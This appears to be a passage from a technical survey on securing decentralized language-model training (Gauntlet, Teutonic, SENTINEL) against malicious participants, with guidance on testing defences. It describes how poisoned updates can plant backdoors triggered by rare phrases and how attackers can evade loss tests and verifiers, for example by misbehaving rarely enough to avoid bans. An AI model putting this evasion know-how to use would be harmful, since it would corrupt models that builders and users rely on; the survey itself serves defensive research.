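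An experiment to test the filtering would have to include participants known to be malicious and count how many of their updates were merged into the model. The reported token count and batch sizes imply roughly 5,500 rounds and more than 90,000 merged pseudo-gradients, so a malicious participant would have had many chances to interfere.

### Harmful updates that can get through

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can do damage before its score falls. With one loss test every five rounds, a trusted participant that turns malicious sends an average of four untested updates before its next test. The quick checks in those rounds don't measure whether its updates are harmful. One bad test may also not be enough to remove a participant with a long good record from the top group.

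Rescaling pseudo-gradients to equal length limits the damage from each update. In a merge of 17, one malicious participant contributes about 6 per cent of the total. Later rounds can often repair that much damage, unless the participant repeats the attack.

Gauntlet's loss test would probably miss a backdoor, as other loss tests do. A participant could train properly on its assigned text and get a high rating while also teaching the model a hidden response to a rare phrase. The assigned-text test shows that the participant used the right text, but it doesn't rule out training on other text as well.

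Gauntlet deliberately allows participants to use more text or better settings than the standard software does, and pays them more if this improves the model. A validator therefore can't detect additional training by repeating a participant's calculation and comparing the results, because there is no single correct result. Requiring one exact calculation would make checking easier, but participants would have no way to improve on it.

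### Reliance on one validator

Several validators can score the same participants on Bittensor. Learn Bittensor's *Incentive Mechanism* explains that each project on the network, called a subnet, has its own scoring rules, which validators apply. A procedure called Yuma Consensus then combines their scores. According to Bittensor's *Anatomy of Incentive Mechanism*, Yuma Consensus takes each validator's stake into account and settles payments every 360 blockchain blocks.

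But this consensus covers only payments. In Gauntlet, only the validator with the largest stake chooses the top group and provides the saved copies of the model from which newcomers start. If it favours an accomplice, the other validators can reduce the accomplice's payment, but the harmful update still enters the model. Lidin and colleagues say future versions could divide these tasks among validators too.

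An honest validator can also fail. During the 72-billion-parameter run, the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which caused participants to fall out of sync. In response, Covenant AI made the validator more stable and revised the rewards.

Control over payments came into dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone and suspending payments to the company's subnets. Steeves denied being able to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. A scheme that relies on payments to keep participants honest also depends on whoever can stop those payments.

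### The successor: one challenger at a time

Four days after Covenant AI left, Steeves rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Participants now train complete models, instead of updates to be merged, and challenge the current best model, called the king. The king's owner receives the subnet's entire payment.

The model card for Teutonic-I, a later model from this competition, describes the test. The evaluator runs the king and the challenger on the same text sequences and calculates the difference in their losses on each one. It then resamples these differences 10,000 times to find a lower bound for the average improvement. The challenger wins only if this bound exceeds 0.0015. The sequences depend on the blockchain entry that records the submission, so challengers can't prepare for particular ones.

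Suppose that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the test uses 10,000 sequences. The standard error is then 0.0005. At the default significance level of 0.001, the lower bound is about 3.1 standard errors below the measured average, so a challenger needs a measured improvement of about

0.0015 + 3.1 × 0.0005 = 0.003

Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. If none had really been better than the king by more than the required margin, about two would have won by chance.

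The winning model had 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3 per cent on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 per cent for Covenant-72B. The participants were free to choose their data and methods, and the model card doesn't describe either, so this result doesn't show that challenges score contributors better than Gauntlet does.

This design helps defenders because it tests every model before accepting it, whereas Gauntlet merges most updates untested. However, a successful attack isn't diluted. A model with a backdoor can win if its loss on ordinary text is low enough, and all later challengers then start from it. The losers' work is also wasted, even if their models contain useful improvements.

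### SENTINEL: when each participant holds only some layers

Gauntlet requires every participant to hold the whole model, which is why the 72-billion-parameter run needed such expensive machines. In pipeline-parallel training, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers. It receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous participant and sends its own to the next. After the last layer, gradients pass back through the participants in reverse order.

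When the model's layers are divided among participants, no participant produces an update to the whole model, and false activations affect everyone working on later layers. Honest participants may send abnormal results because of an attacker several layers earlier. Repeating every calculation on a second machine would expose the attacker but use half of the computing power.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the layers instead. (The method is unrelated to Baltensperger's Sentinel.) Several participants run copies of the same layers on different text. The verifier keeps a running average of their activations and another of their gradients, and measures in four ways how far each new result is from the average. It flags a participant if

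|distance − median distance| ≥ k × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

for any of the four measures. The percentiles come from the last 100 steps. Suppose that the median distance is 1.0 and the percentiles are 0.8 and 1.2. With k = 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.4 and 1.6. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms below about 1 per cent.

When a verifier flags a participant, it warns the verifiers further along so that they don't blame honest participants for the same fault. Five violations lead to a ban, and an extreme one to an immediate ban. The violation count falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row. This protects honest participants from occasional errors, but a participant that misbehaves less than once every 100 steps can avoid a ban as long as none of its violations is extreme.

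Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL with 128 participants, a quarter of them malicious, on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the malicious participants sent | Share of them caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
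| Gradients with noise kept within the normal range | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with the sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1 per cent of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined training. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses have little effect, and they prove that undetected changes can shift the result only in proportion to the detection threshold. But the effect in the last row isn't negligible, because an increase in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means the model gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability on average. In a larger test on a four-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the malicious participants, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

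SENTINEL also needs a more protected setting than Gauntlet. The verifiers must be honest, honest participants must run the first and last layers, and only honest participants may take part in the first 1,000 steps. In each group of participants running the same layers, fewer than half may be malicious. In the main tests, each group of eight was assigned exactly two malicious participants, which guaranteed an honest majority. If 128 participants, 32 of them malicious, were instead assigned to 16 such groups at random, at least one group would lack an honest majority more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger groups reduce this risk but require more participants for the same number of layers.

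The verifiers detect abnormal results but don't measure how useful a result is, so their verdicts couldn't replace the loss test as a basis for payment. They also don't cover the later step in which participants with the same layers merge their updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum for that step and found no significant effect on training.

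## Testing whether a scheme works

Someone who has to accept or reject a scheme needs a trial in which, unlike in the open training runs, they control the attackers.

### Five runs to compare

A basic trial consists of five training runs with the same data, model and number of rounds:

1. Plain averaging without attackers
2. The scheme without attackers
3. Plain averaging with attackers
4. The scheme with attackers
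5. Plain averaging after removing the attackers in advance

The difference between the first two runs shows how much the scheme reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. The third run shows whether the attack does any harm. In one test by Abed and colleagues, updates crafted to look honest lowered the accuracy of plain averaging only from 77.6 to 77.0 per cent, so almost any scheme would have seemed to withstand them.

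The fifth run shows roughly the best result a filter could achieve, because even a perfect filter can't replace the honest data that an attacker withholds. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) made a similar comparison for robust aggregation rules on real hospital data. In a set of skin images from six centres, the largest centre held 53 per cent of the training images. When that centre attacked, the absence of its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under rules that gave every centre equal weight, and the attack itself lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Without this comparison, the whole loss would look like a failure of the defence.

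The tester should choose the scheme's settings before the trial, because tuning a threshold until it stops the known attackers makes the results look too good. The tester should also repeat each run several times. If a scheme stops a backdoor in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, since a scheme that failed that often would pass three runs in a row 5 per cent of the time. After 20 runs without a failure, that limit falls to 14 per cent.

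### What to measure

Suppose that 20 of 100 participants are malicious and that the scheme excludes 25 participants, 15 of them malicious.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | Share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right when everyone is honest | Poor results on a rare class |
| Accuracy under attack | The same share when some participants are malicious | Backdoors |
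| Attack success rate | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer | Large swings between rounds |
| Share of malicious participants caught | 15 / 20 = 75% | How many honest participants the scheme excludes |
| Share of honest participants excluded | 10 / 80 = 12.5% | Whether they hold data that nobody else has |
| Precision | 15 / 25 = 60% | Attackers the scheme missed |
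| Rounds until exclusion | Average number of rounds before the scheme excludes an attacker | Attackers it never excludes, if the average leaves them out |
| Overhead | Extra computing time, traffic and storage compared with plain averaging | Growth with larger models |

Testers can measure error rates per update or per participant, and the results may differ. A scheme that rejects one honest update in ten but never excludes anyone has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per update and zero per participant.

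Measuring only the last round can also mislead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, recommend averaging the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting how much it varies. Suppose that a backdoor's success rate in the last ten of 100 rounds is

75, 10, 60, 5, 75, 10, 70, 5, 80 and 10 per cent.

The final figure, which suggests that the defence worked, depends on when training happens to stop. The average is 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

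### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on how many participants are malicious, not only on how good the test is. Suppose that 2 of 100 participants are malicious, and that a test flags 95 per cent of malicious participants and 5 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.9 malicious participants and 4.9 honest ones, so its precision is

1.9 / (1.9 + 4.9) = 28%

Almost three quarters of the participants it flags are honest. The table shows the same test with other numbers of attackers.

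| Malicious participants, out of 100 | Malicious participants flagged | Honest participants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Most published experiments use about 20 per cent malicious participants, so their precision is a poor guide to precision in a federation with one or two attackers. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would need to lower that rate to about 0.2 per cent to reach 90 per cent precision with two attackers in 100.

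### Why repeating the test may not help

If false alarms are independent from round to round, an honest participant escapes all flags for 20 rounds with a probability of

0.95^20 = 36%

Over 20 rounds, about 64 per cent of honest participants get at least one flag, so excluding participants after a single flag would remove about 63 of the 98 honest ones. If exclusion instead required flags in at least ten rounds, an honest participant would have about a one in 100 million chance of being excluded, while an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of being flagged in each round would almost certainly reach ten.

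But errors aren't independent when they come from a participant's data, which stays largely the same in every round. Suppose that five of the 98 honest participants resemble hospital H, the only hospital that treats a particular rare disease. If the scheme flags these five in every round and never flags the other 93, the average false-alarm rate is still about 5 per cent. After 20 rounds, the scheme excludes both attackers and all five unusual participants, so its precision is 2/7, or 29 per cent, barely higher than after one round.

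Real federations probably lie between these two cases. Malkani found that several robust aggregation rules consistently gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, which held 6 per cent of the training examples. In the other two datasets, however, larger institutions tended to lose influence.

A tester can look for such errors by counting how often each honest participant is flagged. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5 per cent, an honest participant is flagged once in 20 rounds on average, and the chance that any of the 98 is flagged six or more times in those rounds is only about 3 per cent. Ten flags for one honest participant are therefore strong evidence that the scheme misjudges that participant's data.

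### Weaknesses in published tests

*Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan and colleagues, examines how researchers test defences. They classified 50 papers by dataset, data distribution, training algorithm, type of federation, attacks and measures, and identified six common weaknesses. They then re-ran three defences (the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover) under different conditions. FedRecover uses stored updates to repair a model after an attack.

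| Weakness | How common it was | What the new experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% of papers used only MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits | With the trimmed mean, an attack hardly affected accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by up to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 |
| IID data | About 50% | As clothing pictures became less evenly distributed, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 80 to 59%, but only from 88 to 86% without an attack |
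| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | On MNIST, an attack cost 2 points in 50 rounds of federated averaging, compared with 15 points in an earlier test with 2,000 rounds of a slower algorithm |
| No large federations | Only 24% tested cross-device training | With over 300,000 participants, an attack had little or no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% were malicious |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | On the least evenly distributed clothing data, a stronger attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
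| No results for individual participants | All but 4% | On handwriting data under attack, most participants had lower accuracy than the overall figure of 66% |

Overall accuracy can also hide differences between classes. In a CIFAR-10 test where one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others, Khan and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 48 per cent under attack, but the average over the ten classes was 27 per cent.

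FLDetector's results show how much the choice of data and attack matters. When attackers slightly altered their data, it made no mistakes on MNIST and clothing pictures, but on FEMNIST it detected none of the attackers. It also raised no false alarms on FEMNIST, so its false alarm rate alone would have looked perfect.

Khan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. In one MNIST test with 20 malicious participants among 100, FLDetector caught none of the attackers and removed 36 of the 80 honest participants (45 per cent). This raised the malicious share from 20 to 31 per cent, leaving the federation more vulnerable than it would have been without a filter.

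In one test, FedRecover reached about 76 per cent accuracy, while the much simpler method of restarting training with only the honest participants reached about 80 per cent with the same amount of communication. A trial should therefore compare a scheme with the simplest alternative that uses the same resources, as well as with no defence.

None of these three defences uses peer reviewers, but tests of peer evaluation have similar problems. FedReview's 84.6 per cent is overall accuracy against crude attacks, FLShield's 83.4 per cent is accuracy on one attacked class, and PoCQ's 0.58 is precision on different data, so these figures can't be ranked. Shared test software makes fairer comparisons possible. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences, *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides a library for testing robust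 aggregation, and *BackFed* (2025) standardises tests of backdoors.

### Two peer evaluation schemes under the same conditions

When Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with VBFL and LBFL, they also ran all three without an attack and counted the participants each scheme excluded. With the published settings, VBFL and LBFL accepted almost no honest updates on non-IID data after the first few rounds, and the model stopped improving. Each validator compared updates with a model trained on its own data, and that model favoured the classes in that data. Abed and colleagues therefore used the published settings for IID data and, for non-IID data, the loosest settings that kept training going.

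| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates rejected without an attack, non-IID | 0.5% | 10.4% | 80.8% |
| Honest updates rejected without an attack, IID | 0% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy without an attack, non-IID | 77.6% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy without an attack, IID | 78.8% | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Malicious participants excluded, non-IID | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Honest participants excluded, non-IID | 4 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 42 of 80 |

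*The last two rows add up the results of five attacks, each with four malicious participants and 16 honest ones.*

On IID data, VBFL rejected 40 per cent of honest updates but was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. The loss was small because the remaining participants had similar examples.

PoCQ was the only scheme that excluded more malicious than honest participants, with a precision of 67 per cent. But precision depends on the share of attackers, and a fifth of the participants in this test were malicious. In a federation with two attackers among 100 participants, if PoCQ caught 40 per cent of attackers and excluded 5 per cent of honest participants, its precision would be only 14 per cent. PoCQ's designers ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

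### Realistic attacks and worst cases

Khan and colleagues argue that weak tests make defences look too good, and Chen and colleagues argue that unrealistic tests also make attacks look too dangerous. For example, many experiments put a fixed number of attackers in every round. If a server instead picks ten of 100 participants at random, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious to give a 99 per cent chance of at least four attackers in a round. With ten malicious participants among the 100, about a third of rounds would contain no attackers.

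Chen and colleagues tested backdoors against plain averaging, with random selection, uneven data and unreliable devices. Under these conditions, several backdoors that almost always worked in ideal settings became erratic or noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Others still worked well, especially on images and text.

Testing a scheme against realistic attacks shows whether the defence is worth its overhead, and testing it against worst-case attacks shows when it fails. A scheme tested only under realistic conditions may seem to work because the attacks would do little harm even without a defence.

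### Tests to run before accepting a scheme

Testers should decide in advance which results would lead them to reject a scheme. They should also judge each test separately, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, a detector called LoMar caught all the attackers under four kinds of attack, but its detection rate fell below 60 per cent under another.

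Some attacks become harmless in small federations. Malkani points out that with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the usual formula for ALIE makes the attacker send the exact average of all updates, which any defence will survive. Malkani also tried every hospital in turn as the attacker, which is practical in a federation this small. Networks without a server need tests with attackers in different positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that a defence may look effective only because the attackers are poorly placed, and that researchers have no common rule for placing them.

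Schemes also need a demanding test of churn, meaning participants joining and leaving during training. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) describes a simple test in which one participant joins in round 3 and, in a separate run, one leaves after round 5. This shows whether training can continue, but not whether a reputation system can handle a steady stream of newcomers.

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
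| Adaptive attackers | Let the attackers know the scheme's rules and thresholds | The scheme catches far fewer of them than in standard tests, and the model gets worse |
| Malicious reviewers | Have them bad-mouth honest participants in one run and praise accomplices in another | Their influence grows from round to round |
| Intermittent behaviour | Have attackers misbehave every second, fifth, tenth or twenty-fifth round | Their reputation recovers each time and the harm continues |
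| Skewed data | Give one honest participant all the examples of a class | The model never learns that class, although overall accuracy looks normal |
| Churn | Replace a tenth of the participants every ten rounds, and let excluded attackers return under new names | Honest newcomers have no influence, or returning attackers quickly regain theirs |
| No attack | Run the whole training with honest participants only | The scheme keeps excluding participants, or the same few get most of the flags |
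| Realistic scale | Use the planned number of participants, model size, connections and likely share of attackers | Reviews finish too late, most exclusions are wrong, or plain averaging does just as well |
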